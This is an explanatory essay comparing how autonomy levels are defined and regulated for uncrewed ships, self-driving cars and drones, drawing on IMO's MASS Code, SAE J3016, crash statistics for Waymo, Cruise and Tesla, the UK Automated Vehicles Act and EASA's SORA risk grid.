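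The next hazard is divided attention. Giving an operator six ships instead of one lowers the cost per ship. Rødseth and Wennersberg also see a safety benefit, because people lose track of a situation when they watch a single ship on which nothing happens, but they have self-steering ships in mind. An operator can't steer six ships by hand at once. Even with self-steering ships, the estimate of under a minute could be too low if two need help at the same time, which may well happen because ships in the same area can meet the same storm or lose the same satellite connection.

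IMO sets no maximum number of ships per operator. It asks for displays that sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass some ships to another desk. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. Each ship should have its own document setting minimum staffing, and the centre should have a plan that covers all of them. An approval may also be reviewed when a company gives a centre its second ship.

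Someone on the bridge can also feel a ship roll heavily or hit something, while an operator ashore depends on instruments. Under the Code, a stability system should continuously measure the ship's motions, raise an alert when they exceed set limits, and suggest a change of speed or course. Instruments may measure a roll more accurately than a person can, but they are less useful for events the designers didn't think to measure, so the remote-controlled ship is probably at a disadvantage in those events. This is an inference from what the operator lacks, and no accident or trial cited here tests it.

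### Fire, flooding and the people aboard

With nobody aboard to fight a fire or close a valve, a ship's survival depends on whether its designers foresaw the accident, and perhaps on equipment that people can operate from ashore. Wróbel, Krata and Montewka made this point in *Towards the Development of a Risk Model for Unmanned Vessels* (2016), and the 2017 study tested it against real accidents.

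Wróbel and colleagues studied 100 official accident reports from 1999 to 2015, covering 119 vessels, 63 deaths and 28 injuries. The accidents included 33 groundings, 24 fires or explosions, 19 collisions and 9 floodings. For each accident, they asked whether it would have been more or less likely with nobody aboard and, if it had happened anyway, whether the consequences would have been greater or smaller.

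To assess likelihood, they sorted the causes of each accident into 21 categories and judged how removing the crew would affect each one. For example, they expected hardware faults to matter more, because nobody could repair or adjust the equipment at sea. They expected bad planning to matter less, because software and people ashore could check a plan several times. To assess consequences, they looked at what the crew had done. If someone had to inspect a closed compartment or rearrange a system by hand, they judged that the consequences would be greater without a crew. They judged that the consequences would be smaller if people had died or been seriously injured, or if the crew's presence had hindered the response. In some fires, for instance, nobody could release carbon dioxide to smother the flames because a crew member was missing.

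They concluded that collisions and groundings would probably become less frequent, but that accidents such as fires and structural failures could have much worse consequences.

The study is the best evidence here on fire and flooding, but its answers are the researchers' own judgements about ships that nobody had built. They acknowledge that their rules make it easier to score consequences as greater than as smaller, and they left out cyberattacks. They modelled a ship that steers itself and calls an operator when it needs help. The finding about fires should apply to a ship under constant remote control, which also has nobody aboard, but the finding about collisions may not, because a person steers that ship and can make mistakes.

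*The Impact of Autonomous Ships on Safety at Sea* (de Vos, Hekkenberg and Valdez Banda, 2021) points out a further bias in accident reports. Usually nobody reports a fault that the crew fixes, but investigators may record a human error when the crew fails to fix one. A sample of accidents therefore contains crews' failures and few of their successes, which makes removing crews look safer than it is.

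A crew can't always save a ship. After the Manawanui grounded, its crew searched it repeatedly and found no flooding, although the hull was torn. The ship's double-skinned construction and violent movement kept them from measuring the damage.

IMO's fire provisions call for systems that do some of a crew's work. Sensors should detect a fire, and a separate means should confirm it. Operators should be able to locate the fire, follow the smoke and the temperature in neighbouring spaces, and control the extinguishing systems from their stations. They should not lose control of the ship because of a fire confined to one compartment, unless that compartment is directly linked to control. In that case, the ship should stay under control or enter a fallback state. If there is flooding, the stability system should show which compartments are affected.

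The crewed ship is worse in one obvious respect, because an accident on it can kill its crew. De Vos and colleagues argue that fewer people would die at sea even if autonomous ships had as many accidents. They analysed serious accidents from 2000 to 2018 and found that cargo ships under 120 metres offered the largest benefit, because small ships account for most of the lives and ships lost. They also cite the European Maritime Safety Agency, which recorded 696 deaths between 2011 and 2018, 388 in shipping accidents and 308 in workplace accidents such as slips and falls overboard. Taking people off ships could prevent some deaths of both kinds, though the agency's figures don't show how many of the workplace deaths happened in port, where people might still have to work.

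The argument assumes that accidents don't become more common. De Vos and colleagues assumed this, rather than establishing it, because they thought nobody would accept uncrewed ships otherwise. An uncrewed ship can also endanger people on other vessels, and after a collision it has no crew to pull them from the water.

In a fire, the remote-controlled ship is therefore more likely to lose its cargo and spill its fuel, but the crewed ship is more likely to lose people. Anyone who wants to rank them has to decide how to weigh property damage and pollution against deaths, and estimate how likely each outcome is.

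IMO doesn't rank the two ships. Under the Code, each should be as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be, and the risk assessment should cover the people aboard, the environment and the ship. The Code has no rule for trading one against another, so a flag state still has to decide whether fewer crew deaths can make up for a higher chance of losing the ship. Operating the ships may provide better evidence. IMO allows them to start operating under provisional certificates while tests continue, and asks owners to keep detailed data for at least 30 days and give it to accident investigators on request.

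## The six levels of driving automation

Cars allow a better test than ships of whether risk follows the level number, because far more automated cars are in use and governments and insurers keep records of their crashes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, defines the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5.

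SAE International, an association of engineers, published the first edition in 2014, taking most of the levels from a German scale. It wrote the latest edition, from April 2021, with the International Organization for Standardization. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main changes in that edition were a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 and new terms for people who support a car from a distance.

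### Five questions

Someone or something has to steer, control the speed, watch the road and respond to what happens there. SAE calls this work the *dynamic driving task*, which excludes fallback and decisions such as where to go. The level of a feature depends on five questions:

1. Does the software continuously control either the steering or the speed?
2. Does it control both at once?
3. Does it also watch the road and respond to all the hazards there?
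4. Does it also handle fallback?
5. Can it do all this wherever and whenever a typical human driver could?

The level is the number of yeses before the first no.

| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver does one, software the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
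| 2 | Partial | Software | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional | Software | Software | A person, when needed | Limited |
| 4 | High | Software | Software | Software | Limited |
| 5 | Full | Software | Software | Software | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is a Level 1 feature. Adding software that keeps the car centred in its lane makes the system Level 2, but the software will miss some hazards, so the driver has to keep watching. At Level 3 the person can stop watching but has to take over when the car alerts them, or when something obvious breaks, such as a tyre. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, because the software can bring the car to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 vehicles do not exist yet.

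The word "continuously" in the first question excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment when a crash is close. SAE therefore doesn't count it as driving automation, and a car with emergency braking and no other automated feature is at Level 0.

A level describes a feature while it is in use, and one car can have features at several levels. SAE gives the example of a car with Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. Calling the whole car "Level 4" because it can park itself would be a mistake. IMO's MASS Code takes a similar approach, describing a ship's functions one at a time.

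### An empty car at Level 0

Suppose a person in an office drives a car with nobody in it, using cameras and a data link, and no automation is engaged. The car is at Level 0, like an ordinary car from 1970. SAE states that remote driving "is not driving automation", and its table of user roles includes a remote driver at Level 0:

| Where the person is | Levels 0 to 2 | Level 3 | Levels 4 and 5 |
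|---|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle | Driver | Fallback-ready user | Passenger |
| Elsewhere | Remote driver | Remote fallback-ready user | Dispatcher or remote assistant |

IMO puts the equivalent ship, remotely controlled with no seafarers aboard, at degree Three of its four, so the same arrangement is at the bottom of SAE's scale and second from the top of IMO's. Unlike IMO, SAE considers only the work that software does. For this reason, SAE also advises against the word "unmanned", which doesn't distinguish a remotely driven car from one that software drives.

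SAE's scale is more consistent, but its levels don't account for the hazards of remote driving. An empty car driven remotely is at Level 0, the same as a car from 1970, even though it can lose its data link. A regulator who exempted Level 0 vehicles from special rules would exempt the remotely driven car too.

### How far the levels are ordered

SAE describes the levels as "nominal, rather than ordinal". It does not rank them by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment, so Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. The scale also has no fractional levels, such as 2.5.

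This is correct for the three properties SAE names but too strong as a description of the scale. The levels fail Stevens's test for a nominal scale because swapping Levels 1 and 4 would lose information about how many parts of the job have passed to the machine. At each level, the machine does every task it does at the level below. Levels 0 to 4 are ordered by how much work is left to a person, and Level 5 extends that order by removing the limits on where the software can work.

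The order is also less inevitable than it looks. A machine may or may not be able to do each of five things: steer, control speed, watch the road, handle fallback and drive in unlimited conditions. That gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The six levels cover seven of them, since software that only steers and software that only controls speed both count as Level 1. Those two are incomparable, and SAE avoids ranking them by giving them the same number. Many of the other 25 combinations make little sense, such as software that handles fallback but never drives. But leaving them out is part of the reason the levels form a ladder, as it was with IMO's degrees.

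SAE also slips into wording that would make no sense if the level numbers were only names. It refers to "higher levels of driving automation", explains when a feature would not be "demoted" from Level 5 to Level 4, and says its distinctions allow "a step-wise progression through the levels".

The operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the machine works, causes a bigger problem. SAE acknowledges that the domain is independent of how work is split between person and machine, but says that it "collapses these two axes into a single set of levels" for simplicity. An accurate description of most features therefore needs both the level and the domain, a combination that SAE calls a *usage specification*.

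A single level number can hide differences in driving conditions, as SAE's own example shows. Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, is technically much harder to build. The shuttle is higher on the division of work and the open-road system is higher on conditions, so they are incomparable, like the two ships. SAE ranks them by comparing the work first and uses conditions only to separate Level 5 from Level 4, like the buyer who compares floor area first and gardens only to break ties.

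### Crash records from Level 0 to Level 2

A feature's level does not indicate how safe it is. SAE warns against calling a feature "unsafe" just because it is below Level 4. Crash data are needed to determine whether risk rises or falls as the level increases.

Some of the best data on the lower levels come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute. IIHS (2024) describes a study of police-reported crashes in which Jessica Cicchino compared Nissan Rogues that had different equipment:

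| Equipment | Highest level available | Front-to-rear crash rate, compared with cars without crash avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 0 | 49% lower |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 1 | 54% lower |
| Nissan's partial automation system | 2 | 62% lower |

Cicchino doubted that the Level 2 system made cars safer, even though each level appears safer than the last. The system's apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to switch it on. Cars with the system were also more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in crash rates was greatest in the dark. For BMWs, she found that partial automation had no significant effect on the rate of lane-departure crashes.

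Insurance claims followed a similar pattern. Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and neither Level 1 nor Level 2 features reduced claims further. Among BMWs, adaptive cruise control was associated with a larger reduction (25%, against 13% without it), but Level 2 features again brought no significant further reduction. None of these records shows whether the automation was on at the time of the crash, and the cars were between five and eleven years old in 2024, so newer systems may do better.

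The Rogues' largest and best-supported improvement therefore came from equipment that leaves a car at Level 0, so a buyer who judged safety by level would miss it.

Level 2 also has a hazard that Level 0 lacks, because supervising a machine is dull and drivers stop paying attention. The NTSB investigated two fatal crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustangs using Ford's hands-free Level 2 system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* covers another crash, whose 22-year-old driver told the authorities that he had fallen asleep with his Tesla in self-driving mode. These cases show how Level 2 can fail, but not how often it fails or how many crashes it prevents.

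### The handover at Level 3

There are almost no crash data for Level 3, because very few cars have it. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, reviewed 1,493 US crashes of automated vehicles between July 2021 and June 2025, of which only four involved Level 3 prototypes.

Most of the evidence comes from driving simulators. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton published an experiment in which 26 drivers took back control from simulated highway automation when prompted, in non-emergency conditions. Drivers with nothing else to do typically needed about four and a half seconds, and those who were reading needed about six. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 190 metres in six seconds and 800 metres in 26.

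Rødseth and Wennersberg's condition for ships also applies to cars. The software must predict problems further ahead than the time a person needs to respond. SAE says that a Level 3 system will alert the driver to take over in "sufficient time" but gives no number of seconds. If designers allow only for the typical driver, some people will have too little time. Allowing for the slowest drivers requires software that can predict what will happen on the road almost half a minute ahead, and such software may be close to managing without the person.

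This is a reason to expect some risks to be greater at Level 3 than at Level 2, where the driver should already be watching the road. But the drivers in the simulator faced no real danger and knew they were in an experiment, so we can't calculate a crash rate from their times.

### Driverless cars at Level 4

The evidence for Level 4 is much stronger, but nearly all of it concerns one company, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same places, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

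The researchers first had to make the two sets of records comparable. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. With so few crashes, the results for individual cities are uncertain, ranging from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had only just started.

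Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure means about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and other researchers can download the data.

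IIHS and Waymo agree closely on injuries, though both draw on the same federal crash reports. Their San Francisco results look further apart. IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes and Waymo found 90% fewer injury crashes, but these figures count different kinds of crashes over different periods. Waymo's benchmark also leaves out freeways, and its cities get little snow.

Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show that Level 4 cars in general have a low crash rate. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes of cars from Waymo's former rival Cruise and 10 from Zoox, but outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

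### Why nobody can draw the curve

A comparable crash rate for each level would show whether risk moves in only one direction as the level rises. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) collects reports that look suitable for this comparison. It requires companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system or an automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) was in use within the 30 seconds before the crash. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects 3,704 crash reports a year for Level 2 and 5,425 for Levels 3 to 5.

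These totals can't show which is safer. Companies have to report more kinds of crash at Levels 3 to 5. If we count only the more serious crashes, which companies must report within five days, Level 2 has 3,704 reports and Levels 3 to 5 have 2,810. But millions of cars have Level 2 systems, and companies don't have to report how far any of them drive. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also explains that a carmaker may never learn about a Level 2 crash, because the car is privately owned and may not transmit data. Taxi fleet operators know about nearly all of their crashes.

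*Driving with Influence* (Astle and Haus, 2026) compared 657 crash records for Level 2 with 715 for automated driving systems, and noted that companies have mostly confined Level 2 to motorways and automated driving systems to slower roads. A difference between the two groups could therefore come entirely from the roads rather than from who was driving.

Even the kinds of crash depend on how a company uses its cars. In Espeland's data, another road user hit the automated vehicle in 94% of sideswipes between vehicles travelling in the same direction. About a quarter of the driverless cars hit this way were picking up passengers. In one case, a passenger opened a door into the path of a passing car. No car with a safety driver was hit during a pick-up, presumably because few of them carried customers.

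The safety evidence is fairly limited. Level 2 has shown no clear safety benefit over the emergency features usually sold with it, one Level 4 service crashes much less often than human drivers on city streets, and Level 3 is nearly unmeasured. These findings don't support the idea that higher levels are more dangerous. They don't establish that higher levels are safer either, because the Level 4 figures come from a professionally maintained fleet in a few cities, while the Level 2 figures come from private cars with all sorts of drivers.

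### The people behind a Level 4 car

Level 4 cars can still depend on people. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* describes Waymo's service as having no human driver, "either in the vehicle or remotely". A service that fits this description can still have staff who help the cars, because SAE distinguishes a remote driver, who steers and brakes, from a remote assistant, who gives information or advice while the software keeps driving. For example, an assistant might tell a stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag, or draw it a path around roadworks.

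A car can receive assistance often and still be at Level 4, provided it can always reach a safe stop without help. If it sometimes needs a remote person to perform this fallback, it is at Level 3. The level therefore shows whether the car ever needs a person for the fallback, but not how much help it gets on an ordinary day.

Cruise, then owned by General Motors, illustrates both points. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran her over and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the taxi then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

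The taxi moved off to pull over without waiting for a remote assistant. Pulling over is a standard fallback for a Level 4 car, but in this case it caused further injury. How safe a fallback is depends on how accurately the car has detected what just happened. A human driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car, or at least got out to look.

The New York Times reported the following month that Cruise's remote staff had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, replied that cars received help 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas. By either figure the service relied heavily on people, though under SAE's definition that doesn't lower its level.

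On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sends staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights that day, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

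This is the same hazard as one operator ashore looking after several ships. The hazard for ships has only been inferred, but in San Francisco a shared cause made many vehicles need help at once. Crash statistics barely capture this problem, because a car can block a junction without hitting anything. Stopping may be the safest choice for one car but a poor one for a hundred, especially when fire engines need the road. SAE assigns levels to individual features, so its scale doesn't account for risks that arise across a fleet.

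### A label that the manufacturer chooses

Lawmakers have attached duties to the levels, so it matters who assigns a feature's level. SAE says that no set of tests can establish it. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it intends the finished product to work. A prototype designed for Level 4 is therefore classified as Level 4 even when a test driver sits in it, watching the road and ready to brake.

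Two cars can therefore look identical from the pavement, each with software steering and a person supervising, yet be two levels apart because the manufacturer intends to eventually remove the person from only one of them.

California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles cover Levels 3 to 5. A company that tests at these levels must get a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and report its crashes, but a company with a Level 2 system doesn't have to do either. Tesla told the DMV that its Full Self-Driving software was Level 2, and the DMV at first agreed that the testing rules didn't apply. In January 2022, the DMV said it was reconsidering, citing videos of dangerous use and federal investigations.

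Tesla could point out that its drivers had to supervise at all times, but critics could reply that the company had long promised cars that would need no driver, so the cars on the road looked like prototypes of a Level 4 product. Under SAE's definition, the answer depends on what Tesla intended, which crash reports can't establish. Classifying systems by intent also gives manufacturers a reason to describe a system as less capable to a regulator than to customers.

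Separately, California's DMV upheld a judge's finding in December 2025 that Tesla's names for its systems had misled buyers. Tesla avoided a licence suspension by changing its marketing. The software is still Level 2, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), and even owners who use it for nearly every trip remain responsible for the driving. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Tesla now sells the software in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving". In the United States it is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

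California also regulates differences that the levels don't show. The state used to bar autonomous trucks over about 10,000 pounds from testing, whatever their level. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that the DMV has begun to issue permits for heavy trucks, with Aurora and Kodiak among the first companies to receive them. The Teamsters union is suing to overturn the new rules, which also let companies apply to run such trucks without a driver, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026).

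In November 2026 the California DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Walford (2026) writes in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* that Waymo's taxis had driven into an active construction closure in the San Francisco Bay Area, and that the department called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo was at Level 4 before the order and still is. The department restricted where the cars could drive, which is the axis that SAE folded into the levels for simplicity.

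### Duties that increase with the level

NHTSA's crash-reporting rules are stricter for Levels 3 to 5 than for Level 2. For every system from Level 2 up, companies have to report crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involve a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. At Levels 3 to 5, they also have to report crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow, and many that only damage property. NHTSA says the stricter criteria "account for the higher level of automation".

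This could be a mistake if it meant that Level 3 is more dangerous than Level 2, which nobody has shown. NHTSA's 2026 notice gives a better reason, which is that at Levels 3 to 5 the system does all the driving without a driver's involvement. If the company's software was driving, the company is the obvious source of information about what went wrong. This argument relies on how the driving is divided between person and system, which does follow the order of the levels, and doesn't require risk to change in the same order.

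One commenter asked NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports. The agency refused because those reports had already informed many investigations. It also declined to ask companies for their mileage, saying it had designed the system to give early warning of defects, not to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### The British test of self-driving

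The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the levels. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its designers intend a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means equipment controls the vehicle and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately.

A vehicle fails the test if it needs a human supervisor, whether that person is in the driver's seat or in an office. A Level 2 car therefore fails however well it drives, and so does an empty car with a remote driver. Part of the test depends on the manufacturer's intention, as SAE's levels do. But the vehicle also has to be capable of driving safely, and the government decides whether to authorise it. The government's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

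The Act then assigns responsibility according to whether a feature needs a *user-in-charge*, a person in the vehicle who may have to take over after a warning. That person is generally immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but not for ignoring the warning. If a feature doesn't need a user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. Both Level 3 features and Level 4 features that cover only part of a trip could need a user-in-charge, so the legal line doesn't match a step on SAE's scale.

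Parliament also made it an offence to market a vehicle in a way that could confuse people into thinking it can drive itself when it isn't authorised to. This directly addresses the problem behind the Tesla dispute, which a Level 2 label did little to prevent.

The British test is harder to apply than a numbered level. Deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely" requires evidence and judgement, so a manufacturer can't know the answer from the definition alone. Similarly, a shipowner can't predict what a flag state will ask for under the MASS Code. The government has had to write detailed regulations before the Act can take full effect. In June 2025 it was planning for the Act to take full effect in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

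## Drones and the grid of ground and air risk

SAE's levels rank car features by how much of the driving the software does, and mostly leave out where the car goes. European drone law instead sorts flights by how much harm they could do. An *open* flight needs no advance approval, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, stay low and within the pilot's sight, and keep away from crowds. A *specific* flight goes beyond those limits, so the operator (the company or person running the flights) usually needs permission from a national authority. A *certified* flight, such as one carrying passengers, comes under rules like those for ordinary aircraft.

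Autonomy affects this sorting at one point. In the open category, the pilot must be able to keep control of the drone unless the link fails, so a drone that doesn't let anyone intervene belongs in at least the specific category.

Operators assess many specific flights with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation regulators, released the current version as *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted it the following year in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom also use SORA or versions of it.

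### From a flight plan to a level

The operator describes the flight and then works out two risk classes, one for people on the ground and one for crewed aircraft.

The *ground risk class* depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. The operator bases the number of people on the most crowded part of the area where the drone could come down. That area includes a margin for navigation errors and a buffer for the fall. The part of EASA's table for smaller drones is below. A drone has to meet both the size limit and the speed limit of its column.

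| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people involved in the flight | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The operator can then subtract points for safeguards. Flying over a built-up area takes off one point if the drone is too light to break through a roof, because people spend at most about 10% of their time outdoors. A parachute takes off one point if it cuts the risk to people below by about 90%, or two if it cuts the risk by 99% and opens automatically. If the final class is above 7, the flight is outside SORA and the operator should consider the certified category.

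Subtracting points makes sense only if the steps have a known size, and here they roughly do. Each row below the first two allows ten times as many people as the row above, and each column assumes a crash area ten times as large as the last (6.5, 65 and 650 square metres). Multiplying the crash area by the density of people gives the number of people a crash would be likely to hit, so a point means about a tenfold change in that number. SORA can therefore compare a larger drone with a denser suburb without an arbitrary weight, whereas the buyer comparing flats had to decide how much a square metre of garden was worth.

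The *air risk class* runs from a to d and reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. It depends on things like height, nearby airports and whether the ground below is urban or rural. Class a is for airspace with almost no crewed traffic, such as parts of northern Sweden. EASA calls these classes "qualitative", so they are ranks with no fixed distance between them. The operator can lower the class by avoiding busy times and places. If the drone flies beyond the crew's sight, any remaining risk determines how well it must be able to detect and avoid other aircraft.

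The operator then looks up the two classes in a grid to find the flight's *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL), which runs from I to VI:

| Air class | Final ground class 2 or lower | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
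| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

A simple rule reproduces the whole grid. Give the ground classes, from lowest to highest, the levels I to VI, and give air classes a, b, c and d the levels I, II, IV and VI. The flight gets whichever level is higher:

SAIL = max(ground level, air level)

The level determines how much evidence the operator needs for 17 safety objectives, covering matters such as maintenance, crew training and bad weather. At level I, the operator doesn't have to show compliance with nine of them. At level VI, all 17 apply at the strictest standard. The highest levels also set targets for how often operators lose control, which are less than once in 10,000 flight hours at level IV, once in 100,000 at level V and once in a million at level VI.

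EASA has the same target for every level, fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, so a higher level doesn't mean that an approved flight is more dangerous. A flight at level VI needs more safeguards than one at level I because it would be more dangerous if both had the same safeguards.

### A delivery drone over a suburb

Suppose a delivery drone is 1.8 metres across, weighs 10 kg and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. It flies low over a suburb with 1,500 people per square kilometre, beyond its pilot's sight and well away from any airport. Its ground class is 6, which falls to 5 because most people are indoors. The air class is usually c for low flights over built-up areas in uncontrolled airspace. These two classes put the flight at level IV.

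The level follows roughly from EASA's target of one death per million hours. At this density, a crash area of 65 square metres contains about 0.1 people on average. If nine-tenths of people are indoors, a crash hits about 0.01 people, and SORA assumes that most impacts kill. One loss of control per 10,000 hours then causes about one death per million hours.

The next table changes one thing at a time, except in the row that combines two safeguards:

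| Change to the flight | Final ground class | Air class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | c | IV |
| City with 20,000 people per square kilometre | 6 | c | V |
| Top speed of 40 metres per second | 6 | c | V |
| Controlled airspace beside an airport | 5 | d | VI |
| Parachute that cuts the risk by 90% | 4 | c | IV |
| Observers who watch the sky for other aircraft | 5 | b | IV |
| Both the parachute and the observers | 4 | b | III |
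| Software that flies without letting a pilot intervene | 5 | c | IV |

The parachute could prevent nine out of ten deaths on the ground, but it doesn't lower the level by itself because the air risk still requires level IV. This is reasonable, since a parachute doesn't protect a helicopter in the drone's path. The observers don't lower the level by themselves either, because the ground risk also requires level IV. Using both safeguards lowers it to III. This matters to the operator because EASA has to verify the drone's design at level IV, while at level III the national authority can accept a statement from the designer.

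In the last row, replacing the pilot with software doesn't change the level, because neither risk class depends on who or what steers. People still affect the result when they reduce a particular hazard, as the observers do. Software could make the flight safer or more dangerous, but the operator would have to account for that in the evidence for the safety objectives.

That evidence may be hard to apply to a drone without a pilot, because six of the 17 objectives concern the crew or human error. EASA also defines a flight as "in control" when the remote crew can manage the situation, which is awkward if the design prevents the crew from intervening.

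SORA therefore has an ordered scale without ranking drones by autonomy. The order comes from quantities an operator can measure or look up before the flight, such as population density and speed. A regulator who disagrees with a level can check each input separately, which is much harder when a manufacturer assigns a single number based on its own intentions.

### What the level leaves out

A flight over this suburb in airspace closed to other aircraft has ground risk class 5 and air risk class a. A flight over nearly empty fields in busier airspace could have classes 2 and c. The two flights are incomparable because the suburban one has the higher ground risk and the rural one has the higher air risk. SORA puts both at level IV, so the level alone doesn't show whether the main danger is to pedestrians or to pilots.

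EASA limits this loss by using the air class in a separate rule. If both flights are beyond the pilot's sight, the suburban flight needs no system for avoiding aircraft, while the rural flight needs a fairly good one. The bands also lose some detail, since a suburb with 600 people per square kilometre gets the same ground class as one with 4,900.

Operators also have to keep a drone from flying away into neighbouring areas, and this duty becomes lighter as the level rises. For example, a 2.5-metre drone, too light to break through roofs, might fly next to districts averaging 20,000 people per square kilometre, with no large outdoor crowds nearby. It would need medium containment at level II but only low containment at level III, because a drone at level III should lose control less often, a trade-off that few tiered rules allow.

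Some risks don't affect the level. EASA leaves collisions between two drones to a future version, and excludes security, privacy and damage to the environment. The safety target is a rate per flight hour, so it doesn't depend on the size of a fleet. A drone that flies 1,000 hours a year and exactly meets the target would kill someone about once in a thousand years, while a fleet of 1,000 such drones would kill someone about once a year at the same level. EASA does recommend looking for shared causes of failure when several drones fly together, the kind of problem that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

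The targets come from a comparison with crewed aviation. The UK CAA is working with JARUS to provide newer accident data, according to its *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*.

### Three scales for the drone's autonomy

Engineers have also tried to rank drones by autonomy. In the early 2000s, Bruce Clough and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed the *Autonomous Control Levels*, which run from 0 for a remotely piloted aircraft to 10 for a fully autonomous one. Gyagenda and Roth describe the scale as a chart that compares perception, analysis, decision-making and capability.

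The higher levels also depend on how well aircraft work together. Around the middle of the scale, the descriptions change from one drone replanning its own route to several drones coordinating, and later to swarms. A single drone that delivers parcels without human help doesn't fit any level well, because it is more independent than a remotely piloted aircraft but doesn't coordinate with other aircraft as the upper levels require.

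In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem by separating the *level* of autonomy, meaning how little human help a system needs, from its *scope*, meaning how much it can do. They point out that the two can conflict, because a system that does more may have some tasks it can't manage alone.

The Pentagon used the Autonomous Control Levels in its drone roadmaps of the early 2000s to plot how autonomous its aircraft were and how autonomous it wanted them to become. A rough scale is reasonable for this purpose because nobody's safety depends on the exact number. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that it stop using autonomy levels altogether.

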